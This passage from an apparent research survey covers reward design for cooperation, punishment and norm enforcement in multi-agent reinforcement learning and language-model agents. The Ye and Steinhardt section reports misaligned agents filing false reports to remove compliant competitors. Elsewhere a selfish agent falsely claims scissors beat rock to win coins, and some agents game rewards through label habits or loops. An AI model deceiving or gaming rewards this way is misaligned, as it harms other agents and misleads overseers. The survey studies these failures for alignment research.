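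The silly rule tended to help more when there were more players, more types of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though none of these trends was steady.

### Learning the norm from other agents' sanctions

In the berry experiment, the environment decides what counts as a violation. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents work this out from one another. Every agent can observe every sanction in the group, along with every occasion when someone could have punished and did not. Each agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts from a single image whether the group would punish the agent in view. It then receives an intrinsic reward for punishing in line with that prediction:

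$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +a & \text{if it punishes and } p \ge 0.5 \\ -b & \text{if it punishes and } p < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the group would punish. In the main experiments $b$ was twice $a$, so the penalty for punishing against the group's pattern was larger than the reward for following it.

One of the two test games, Allelopathic Harvest, has red, green and blue berries, and each color grows faster as it fills more of the map. The sixteen agents do best if they all plant the same color, but half of them get double reward from red and the other half from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent takes on the color it last planted and can turn gray when it eats, so others can spot free riders. The first hit from a beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards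 removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind.

Groups with the classifier and its reward coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners in both games, over 20 training runs in the berry game and 10 in Cleanup. Their number of hits was about the same as ordinary learners' in the berry game and higher in Cleanup, but agents were more likely to be hit if they were free-riding or planting a minority color. A test of enforcement needs to break sanctions down by what the targets were doing, since the total number would have shown no improvement.

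The norms that emerged depended partly on chance. If early random behavior favored blue, agents learned to punish departures from blue, and some groups settled on a color that no member preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their design might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms in some games.

The added reward also comes close to building in vengeful spite. It rewards an agent for punishing someone the group disapproves of, even if the punishment changes nothing, so an agent that maximizes it would keep punishing in the last round. However, the reward is for firing the beam, and a harmless beam would earn just as much. The experiment did not test how trained agents generalize, so it does not show whether they come to value the act of punishing, the group's approval or the damage.

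### Language models with the power to punish

In recent work, Teo gave similar powers to Qwen 2.5 language models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and had them play the shared-pot game for ten rounds. The option to sanction did not increase cooperation, and some models punished high contributors from the first round. Revenge, one explanation for antisocial punishment, cannot account for this because nobody had been punished yet, and there was almost no retaliation in later rounds either. However, small models may have misunderstood the task, and these models are well behind current ones.

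In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models choose each round between a group whose members can sanction one another and a group without sanctions. Sanctioning lowers an agent's own payoff, which creates a second dilemma because everyone benefits from enforcement, but each agent does better if someone else does it. The models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride. One classic response is a metanorm, a rule for punishing those who fail to punish, and *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) builds this into simulated societies of language models. A metanorm complicates the tests, because an agent may then sanction only to avoid being sanctioned itself. In reinforcement learning, *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) objects that many earlier designs merely added a punishing action, and trains agents to learn when punishment is effective.

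*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) shows most clearly how agents can turn enforcement against those who comply. Its agents compete for users' votes on social media, compete as chatbots, or share a fishery. Any agent can report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a report immediately removes the target, which earns nothing from then on. Half the agents in each population are misaligned. In one set of experiments, the misaligned agents come from a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, with no examples of reporting.

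In the social media and chatbot settings, the misaligned agents filed many false reports, and the system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to strategy. Removing any competitor frees up votes in the first two settings, whereas in the fishery the rivals most worth removing are those that overfish. This suggests that the agents harmed others for gain rather than out of spite, because their false reports depended on what they stood to gain. The explanation is incomplete, since removing a careful fisher would also leave more fish for the rest.

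Agents that the researchers had instructed to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery far more often, and most agents were gone within three rounds. In some of their written reasoning, the fine-tuned agents openly discussed using reports to eliminate competitors, which no well-behaved agent did. Such reasoning is useful evidence of a motive, but its absence shows little because an agent may not write its motive down.

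The most reliable remedy was to track each reporter's record. An agent with $v$ valid and $f$ false reports has the reliability score

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

where $k$ sets the penalty for false reports. A new agent starts at 2/3, and the system checks a target once the scores of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3. With $k = 3$, one false report halves the reporter's score to 1/3 and a second reduces it to 1/6. Persistent false accusers thus lose their influence, while an honest agent can recover from a mistake. This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. Removing anyone whose report failed the check worked very well against blatant abuse, but in one case it did worse than removing agents at random, because it also removed honest agents that had made mistakes.

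### What the Harvest fines can tell us

In Harvest, a single envious agent's fines led the others to overharvest less, but a great deal of reward was lost. Hughes and colleagues describe this as punishing defectors, but few of the five questions can be answered from their published data.

The reported results do not break down the fines by target, so it is unclear whether agents were fined for overharvesting. The envy term lowers an agent's reward whenever a co-player is ahead, whether or not that co-player overharvested. At the strongest envy weight, if the other three co-players are level with the envious agent, fining the leader raises the agent's reward on that step once the leader is about 3.8 points ahead.

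The data also don't show whether fines on an agent stopped once it began to harvest carefully. The large losses alongside sustainable harvesting suggest that fining continued, but new violations could also explain them. Counting each agent's fines before and after it changed its behavior would settle this.

No published work reports fines near the end of a 1,000-step episode, when little future harvest is left to protect, separately from earlier ones. The best evidence on whether punishment persists when it cannot deter anything comes from Take apples, where envious agents still destroyed a richer player's apples. That result counts against a purely deterrent motive in agents with the same reward, but it comes from a different game.

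Every fine took a fixed amount of reward from its target and a fixed amount from the agent that imposed it, so agents could vary only how often they fined one another. The effects of changing either amount remain untested. Fining early in training is also weak evidence of motive, since even the selfish agents that McKee and colleagues trained fined one another often before they learned to stop.

A log of who fined whom, when, and what the target had just done would be enough to settle most of the open questions. Testing persistence, scale and cost properly would require new runs with frozen targets and different fines.

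### Threats that training never corrects

Sanctions are hardest to judge when they deter so well that nobody has to carry them out. A standard example is grim trigger, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier, defecting against grim trigger gains 1 point immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). With a discount factor $\gamma$, it is not worthwhile if

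$$1 < \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the later loss is worth 198 points, far more than is needed to cancel a gain of 1. A milder strategy that defects for one round and then forgives imposes a loss of 1.98, which is also enough.

Two players using grim trigger cooperate in every round, and so do two players using the milder strategy. Their rewards are identical, so training has no reason to prefer one to the other. The policy gradient shows why:

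$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $J$ is the agent's expected return, $Q(s,a)$ is the return expected from action $a$ in state $s$, and $d(s)$ measures how often the agent visits that state. If nobody defects, $d(s)$ is zero for every state that follows a defection, so those states contribute nothing to the update, whether the agent would respond to a defection with one round of punishment or a thousand.

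Macé and colleagues warn about this generalization failure. They add that a system may learn a direct preference for punishing more easily than a calculation of how much punishment is useful. An agent with that preference would be vengeful even though its record would contain only cooperation.

In real training, agents explore and so sometimes defect by accident. After one accidental defection, both players lose about 198 points in discounted future reward under grim trigger, compared with about 2 under the milder strategy, so training strongly favors forgiveness. But this effect weakens as the agents' behavior settles and accidents become rare. Neural networks also use the same weights in many states, so later training on other situations can make the unused response to defection harsher or milder.

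Vinitsky and colleagues ran into a related problem. Once agents stopped a disapproved behavior, the classifier received no new examples of it. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. The researchers could not establish why, but the classifier may have forgotten how to judge the behavior, allowing it to resume. They avoided the problem by freezing the classifier early in training. Freezing preserves the standard the agents have already learned, even if it was too harsh to begin with.

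An experimenter can observe an unused threat of punishment only by triggering it. A scripted co-player can defect once and cooperate from then on, while the experimenter counts the rounds until the agent stops punishing it. With these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.99, one round of punishment is enough to deter defection, so longer punishment needs another explanation, such as uncertainty about whether the co-player will defect again.

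## Moral rewards for language-model agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Unlike the agents in Cleanup and Harvest, which began by moving at random, a language model starts with habits it picked up from human text, some of them cooperative. Reinforcement learning can strengthen or erase these habits, depending on the reward. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) turned two ideas from moral philosophy, duty and the greatest total good, into rewards for a small language model playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model learned to cooperate, but the paper's own tests cast doubt on whether it learned the principles behind the rewards.

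### How models play without moral training

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games in which the profitable move is unethical. A player can misreport earnings to a business partner, train a product on users' private data, or make a household cleaning product cheaply by polluting. Across nine models, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more in these scenarios than in a neutral version of the games, and less when a low payoff could end the game early.

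In the main tests, each model faced one co-player that always cooperated and one that always defected. A low score is not always a fault, because a model that answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection would score only a little over 50 percent. A model can score much higher only by letting the defector exploit it. Returning a defection is harder to excuse when it harms a third party, yet most models behaved worst in the privacy story, where the users lose, and best in the earnings story, where only the partner does. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models treat a partner better than a competitor.

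Newer models differ just as widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation rates were 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last.

These figures can change with the prompt. In one of the four dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 91 percent of the time when its prompt showed the last two rounds and 2 percent when it showed the last 80. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports significant differences in Prisoner's Dilemma play when only the format of the model's assigned persona changes.

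Ordinary training on an agent's own reward makes the agent less cooperative. Piche and colleagues found that models from several families at first earned more in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma than mutual defection would give them, but drifted to defection during training.

Competition between users could have a similar effect without any training. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for group dilemmas, with instructions to serve either the group or themselves. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games, and total reward fell to between 4 and 23 percent of the possible range. In groups of four, it was between 57 and 91 percent.

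### Four rewards for one game

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model receives a description of the game and the previous moves, then answers with one of two neutral labels, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The goal stated in the prompt is always the "highest possible score," whichever reward is used in training.

The training method is PPO, the algorithm behind the retested Cleanup and Harvest agents. It compares the probability of each answer under the updated model with its probability under the model that gave it. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ is the answer's advantage (its reward minus the expected reward), PPO maximizes

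$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The clip keeps the ratio of new to old probability within a narrow band. At a typical setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an answer starts with a probability of 50 percent, raising it above 60 percent brings no further gain in that update. This limits how much one lucky game can change the model's policy.

The four rewards are:

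- **Game payoff.** The model receives its own points.
- **Duty.** The model loses 3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise receives zero. Tennant and colleagues call this reward deontological, after the branch of ethics concerned with duties.
- **Summed payoffs.** The model receives both players' points. This is the utilitarian reward.
- **Payoff plus duty.** The model receives its own points minus the duty penalty.

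The table shows the immediate gain from defecting instead of cooperating, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier. Each figure applies whether the co-player cooperates or defects in the current round.

| Reward | Co-player has just cooperated | Co-player has just defected |
|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | +1 | +1 |
| Duty | −3 | 0 |
| Summed payoffs | −2 | −2 |
| Payoff plus duty | −2 | +1 |

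Rewarding the sum of both players' payoffs favors cooperating with everyone. The combined reward favors tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

Training ran for 1,000 episodes, with five random seeds for each condition. The co-player was either a fixed tit-for-tat program or a second language model that was learning at the same time. Tennant and colleagues excluded about one in six early runs from the results because training failed.

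### What the agents learned

Agents trained on the game payoff learned to defect. Agents trained on the duty reward or on summed payoffs learned to cooperate, even though they were still prompted to get a high score.

Defecting is a poor long-run strategy against tit-for-tat. Each defection gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, so a selfish agent would cooperate if it gave the next round more than a third of the weight of the current one. The selfish result therefore probably reflects training on immediate payoffs as much as selfishness. The moral rewards thus had to correct a disregard for both the other player and the future.

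In a second experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained agents on the game payoff for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. After the switch, the agents defected less, but they did not cooperate as much as agents trained on a moral reward from the start, which had received twice as much moral training.

The duty reward's success is not obvious, because two players who both keep defecting already receive zero, the highest reward available, since neither is betraying a cooperator. The penalty can change their behavior only if one of them occasionally cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, the agent has to cooperate by chance, which makes tit-for-tat cooperate in the next round, and then lose 3 for defecting in that round. Rewarding the sum of both players' payoffs avoids this problem, because cooperating raises the total by 2 even against a defector.

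Switching to a moral reward can undo selfish habits, but this result does not show whether selfish training would undo moral habits just as easily.

### An act instead of an aim

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained agents, without further training, in four other two-player games: Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Defective Coordination reverses the usual meaning of the moves, since both players do best when both "defect."

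Some of the cooperative behavior carried over, but the agent trained on summed payoffs also kept cooperating where the pair would have earned more by doing something else. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 4, mutual cooperation gives each 1, and mismatched moves give both nothing. An agent maximizing the total would defect whenever it expected its partner to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always raises the total, so the reward taught the agent to cooperate without teaching it to distinguish cooperating from raising the total.

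Models can make this error without moral training. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues used in 2026, everyone gets the full benefit if half the group contributes, and any further contribution is wasted. Strategies that models wrote for the good of the group contributed too often. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies contributed 91 percent of the time, averaged over every possible history of play in a group of four.

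A further test by Tennant and colleagues casts doubt on whether the agents had even learned to choose an action, rather than just a label. They swapped the meanings of the two labels, so that the label for cooperating now stood for defecting. An agent that chose by reading the payoffs would switch labels and play as before. But the swap changed the agents' behavior, so at least part of what they had learned was tied to the labels. A fixed preference for one label would earn full reward in training, and an evaluator who kept the same labels would mistake it for a moral disposition.

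The duty reward has a different weakness. It permits any action against a defector. Suppose agents could give up 1 point to take 3 from a co-player who has just defected. Doing so would lower the reward by 4 under summed payoffs and by 1 under payoff plus duty. It would not change the reward under duty alone, so an agent could show vengeful spite, in the sense of Macé and colleagues, and still get a perfect score. Training on duty alone therefore leaves the agent's treatment of defectors to chance, or to whatever the model absorbed from human text, where revenge is common.

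The designer also has to decide in advance which move counts as a betrayal. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Bach or Stravinsky neither move wrongs anyone. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant et al.) includes among the weaknesses of rewards defined in advance like this that they are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users, and proposes combining them with reward models learned from people's preferences.

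The Prisoner's Dilemma may also be the wrong game to train on. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35 percent, but only when the training used repeated public goods games rather than games of reciprocity between pairs. Public goods games may work better because reciprocity between two players can serve an agent's own interest, whereas in a larger group it is harder to repay one player's contribution. The effect also depended on matching the game's complexity to the model's ability.

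### Rewarding the reasoning

If an agent can pick the right move for the wrong reason, a designer might also try to reward the reason. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for each of three ethical frameworks (utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics). They trained the models on written dilemmas with two options each, for which Claude Sonnet 4 had labeled the option that fit each framework. They used only dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed.

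The model received 3 points for the labeled choice, lost 1 for the other choice and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It could also earn 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points.

| Framework | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Duty-based | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores come from 50 dilemmas that were not among the 119 used for training, so they show more than memorization. An and Du calculated them by taking the share of choices that fit each of the three frameworks and rescaling the shares to add up to 1, with a function that enlarges the differences. They also chose the best training checkpoint by its score on the same 50 dilemmas, which inflates the result. The duty-based model's score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

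The reward for reasoning is based on vocabulary. An and Du point out that it cannot make a wrong choice score higher than a right one, since a wrong choice with every bonus earns 1 point and a right choice with none earns 3. But a model that picks the labeled option by habit and then adds the expected terms still earns the full reward, so the reward does not ensure that the stated reasoning led to the choice.

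Rewarding a model for following a moral framework can mean rewarding it for choosing harm. One of the dilemmas concerns a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, so utilitarian training on that case would give the model 3 points for choosing to kill and deduct 1 for refusing.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) replaces the word list with a second model that grades the reasoning, and tests both kinds of reward under hostile instructions.

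### Training on a utility function

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) wrote down a utility function, calculated the best strategy for hundreds of versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the worked solutions. They used no reinforcement learning. In their games, each player is equally likely to move first, and the second player sees the first player's move before replying.

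Their moral agent follows a model from economics called *homo moralis*:

$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{own payoff given beliefs about others}] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\text{own payoff if others acted the same way}]$$

The second term is a version of Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to follow the same rule. Lu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.5, so the two terms counted equally. A selfish agent had $\kappa = 0$. Each agent trained on only 400 examples. The table compares average cooperation rates over six sets of payoffs with results from an earlier study of 112 people.

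| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish training | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral training | 98% | 89% | 6% |

On average, the moral agent behaved much like untrained GPT-4o, but it responded to the payoffs in a way that GPT-4o did not. In one game, two cooperators get 45 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player gets 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, players would average 50 rather than 45. In this game, the moral agent's rate of cooperation in reply to cooperation fell to 32 percent, while GPT-4o's stayed at 90 percent. Tennant and colleagues' summed-payoff agent failed this kind of test.

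But the moral agent did not always follow its formula. In the next game, mutual cooperation pays 55 each, and the payoffs when only one player defects are unchanged. The agent said it expected 90 percent of first movers to cooperate. Given that belief, defecting in reply would raise its own expected payoff by about 16 points and lower the payoff from the universal rule by only 5. With equal weights on the two payoffs, defecting scores higher under the formula, but the agent cooperated every time.

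Lu and colleagues also estimated $\kappa$ from the agents' choices. It rose from 0.05 in GPT-4o to 0.41 in the moral agent, close to the intended 0.5. In the selfish agent it rose to 0.17, though it should have been zero. That agent always cooperated when moving first, even though defecting was more profitable given its own stated beliefs. The researchers suspect this happened because many of the training examples they chose had first-move cooperation as the right answer.

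Describing the selfish or moral preferences in the prompt worked less well. It changed how often GPT-4o cooperated, but the changes did not follow the payoffs.

### Cooperation without a moral term

Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues adapted for language models, gives agents no reward for virtue or for others' gains. It assumes that the co-player tends to choose whatever brings it the most reward, so an agent can encourage good treatment by making it worthwhile. Where ordinary training uses the agent's own advantage, $A_t$, Advantage Alignment uses

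$$A_t + \beta\,G_t\,A'_t, \qquad G_t = \gamma\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k$$

where $A'_t$ is the co-player's advantage, $G_t$ summarizes how well the agent has been doing, with recent rounds counting most, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term.

The product $\beta G_t$ acts like the weight $w$ on a co-player's payoff, except that it changes during the game and is negative after a run of bad rounds. If only immediate payoffs count, the update therefore favors cooperation once $\beta G_t$ exceeds the usual threshold of 1/3.

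In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round, almost the 3 points earned by full cooperation. Without the added term, they averaged 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. The trained agents cooperated with a program that always cooperates, but lost the first round to one that always defects and then defected too. Untrained models could behave similarly when prompted to reciprocate, but prompting did not produce robust cooperation in the two more complex bargaining games.

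The main benefit of Advantage Alignment over a fixed moral reward is protection against exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B in their coin-splitting game. The selfish agent learned to take more and more, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. When they trained a selfish agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher reward. The summed-payoff reward teaches an agent to cooperate unconditionally, which gives a selfish partner no such incentive to cooperate.

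Advantage Alignment does not protect partners who never retaliate. In the coin game, its agents scored 44.9 against unconditional cooperators, who scored 37.1. In a version with several kinds of items and no messages, the scores were 134 and 102.7. Tennant and colleagues' duty penalty directly targets this kind of exploitation.

Training also requires access to the co-player's rewards, though the finished agent does not need them. So far the method has worked only on Qwen-2.5 models. All three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, failed when the model began producing malformed text.

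The negative weight after bad rounds teaches the co-player not to be greedy, but the agent itself could be learning either deterrence or a taste for revenge. $G_t$ also measures how the agent has fared rather than how the co-player has acted, so bad luck can lower it too. Piche and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing games that share the same random events. In the coin game, they describe an agent that punished a greedy partner in round seven and was cooperating again by round nine, after the partner had resumed cooperating. This behavior is consistent with both deterrence and a forgiving form of revenge.

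## What remains when the added reward is removed or the game changes

The moral rewards in these experiments applied only during training. Once training stops, an agent no longer learns from any reward, and its policy chooses actions from observations alone. The effect of removing an added reward therefore depends on whether the agent keeps learning and whether the game stays the same.

If the designer stops updating an agent's policy and leaves the agent in its training game, removing the added reward does not change its behavior. An agent that learned to cooperate when its reward gave a weight of 1/2 to its co-player's payoff keeps cooperating in that game, though it may act differently in others.

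Testing a frozen policy in a new game is more informative, because the agent has to act in situations its training did not cover. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of their two labels, the agents' choices changed, so the agents had partly learned to choose a label regardless of its meaning. An agent can also do harm in a new game just because it misunderstands the rules.

If the agent keeps learning but now receives only extrinsic reward, behavior that was worthwhile only because of the added term should fade. Harmful behavior that the term had made unrewarding may return, depending on the game's payoffs and what the agent has retained.

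### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Designers often add rewards only to speed up learning, but a poorly designed reward can become a goal in itself. If a robot earns a point for each step toward a door and loses nothing for stepping away, it can earn points forever by walking in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

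$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. Over a whole episode, each potential along the way enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_t \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so the best policy is the same with the hints as without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward of another form may make the agent learn a worse policy. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that these hints have the same effect on a Q-learner as adding $\Phi(s)$ to its initial value estimates.

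Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended both results to several agents. The usual target is then a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If the co-players' policies are fixed, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy an agent might choose, so the agent's best reply and all the equilibria stay the same. But the shaping rewards affect what agents try early on, which can change the equilibrium they reach.

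Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game for two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe branch with a reward of 9 and a risky branch where the reward is 10 if the two agents' actions match and −10 if they don't. They ran each condition 100 times.

| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favors matching | Matching in 100% |
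| Potential that favors mismatching | Matching in 0%; they took the safe 9 |
| Fixed bonuses, largest for mismatching | Mismatching |

The misleading potential led the agents to a poorer equilibrium, but it could not make them settle on mismatching, which is not an equilibrium. The fixed bonuses could, because they added 10 for entering the risky branch and another 30 for mismatching, and neither amount was subtracted later. With the bonuses included, mismatching earned 30 in total and matching only 20.

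Like the fixed bonuses, social-preference rewards such as prosocial weights, envy and guilt generally change which actions are worthwhile. A weight $w$ on a co-player's reward adds $w$ times the co-player's return over an episode, which depends on what the agent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, cooperating with a cooperator adds $3w$ to the agent's reward and defecting against one adds nothing, whereas a potential-based reward would have to add the same amount in both cases.

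A designer could turn an inequity penalty into a potential, so that the agent would lose reward as a gap opened and get it back as the gap closed. This would require the state to include everyone's reward traces. Hughes and colleagues attribute the success of their penalties mainly to early warning, which this version would keep without changing the equilibria. They did not test this version. If it failed where the ordinary penalty succeeded, early warning would not be the full explanation.

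### Why cooperation can outlast its reward

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting changes an agent's total reward by $3w - 1$. Once the designer lowers the weight $w$ below 1/3, defection is dominant again, and further learning favors it. Lowering $w$ slowly only delays the return to defection.

The delay can be long enough to mislead an evaluator. For a simple policy-gradient learner that cooperates with probability $p$, each update changes the log-odds of cooperating in proportion to

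$$p(1-p)(3w-1)$$

At $w = 0.3$, the pressure toward defection is a tenth of what it is at $w = 0$. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 1/25 of its value at $p = 0.5$, because an agent that rarely defects has few chances to learn that defecting earns more reward. A strongly trained cooperator can therefore look stable for a long time after the designer removes the added reward.

A stag hunt is different because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without the added reward. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, a selfish player prefers hunting if its partner hunts with a probability above 3/4, and weighting both players' payoffs equally lowers this threshold to 3/8. If the prosocial reward has led both players to hunt almost all the time, hunting is still each player's best choice after the reward is removed. If the designer removes it when both hunt 60 percent of the time, which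 is above 3/8 but below 3/4, the players start learning to forage instead.

The difficulty in such games is reaching cooperation in the first place. Suppose two players who hunt together get 4 each, a player who forages beside a lone hunter gets 3, two foragers get 1 each and a lone hunter loses 10. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves that ordinary policy-gradient learners starting from random policies then reach joint hunting with a probability of at most 16 percent. If they train instead on $N$ randomly altered versions of the payoffs, the probability that at least one version leads to joint hunting is at least $1 - 0.6^N$, or 99.4 percent for ten versions. The altered payoffs are needed only to find the cooperative behavior.

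An added reward can leave a particular game's equilibria unchanged even if it is not potential-based. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, studied two households that both want to run an appliance at the same hour. If both do, each pays a congestion cost of 1. If one moves to another hour, it pays 1.5 and the other pays nothing. Taking turns cuts the average cost by 25 percent and is an equilibrium if the households value the future enough. With a discount factor of 0.51, just above the minimum, most of 1,000 simulated populations still failed to take turns. A bonus for mutually beneficial cooperation led them to do so without changing the game's pure equilibria, those in which nobody randomizes between strategies. Turn-taking should therefore continue after the bonus is removed, though Perera and colleagues did not test this.

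Cooperation can also be an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the game is repeated and players retaliate against defection. But agents trained with a prosocial weight above 1/3 don't need to learn to retaliate. They may therefore fail to do so once the weight is removed, and cooperation would then be unstable.

Removing a prosocial term creates pressure to harm other agents only when harm is profitable, as in Gathering when apples are scarce, or when the remaining reward depends on how an agent's returns compare with others'.

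### Experiments that switch the reward off

The clearest removal experiment is in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018). Two simple learners, each with a single number that sets its probability of cooperating, played one of three games for 4,000 episodes. A separate planning agent observed their moves and could raise or lower each player's reward by up to 3 points. It learned which incentives to offer by predicting how they would change the players' next updates. The researchers then turned the planning agent off and let the players learn for another 4,000 episodes. The table shows the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

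| Game | Never any incentives | Incentives on | After 4,000 episodes without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Mutual cooperation fully survived only in the Stag Hunt, the only one of these games where it is a stable equilibrium without incentives. In Chicken, the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. A player gained only half a point by defecting against a cooperator in this version, so mutual cooperation may still have been slowly declining when the runs ended.

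Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the relapse was incomplete. The pair's total payoff is 2 when both players defect, and each player who cooperates adds 2. The average total after the second phase was 2.60, so the two players' cooperation rates must still have added up to about 30 percentage points, compared with about 1 for pairs that never had incentives. Usually at most one of the two still cooperated, so mutual cooperation was rare.

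In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planning agent was handing out almost no rewards or penalties by the time the researchers turned it off. It had begun by rewarding cooperation, but once defection became rare, punishing the occasional defector required less intervention. The players were still cooperating because defection would be punished, even though the small amounts handed out made the incentives look unnecessary.

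Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, show how behavior can outlast its reward even when the environment provides no other incentive for it. Their agent moves around a small grid. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reaches a green square. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, an ordinary PPO agent soon stopped going to the square, since moving now brought only penalties. A second agent had also trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, this agent learned from the predictions instead and kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

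After training with one obstacle, the second agent also did better in grids with five if it kept learning from predicted rewards than if the researchers froze its policy. The predictions had to be accurate, though. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted reward rose while it reached the square less often, because it had learned to move in loops that the network overvalued.

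The method also reportedly preserves helping, in a version where the caregiver rewards the agent for moving a boulder out of another player's way. But the method isn't restricted to helpful behavior. An agent that had learned to predict rewards for harming rivals could in principle keep rewarding itself for harm even after the designer removed those rewards from the environment.

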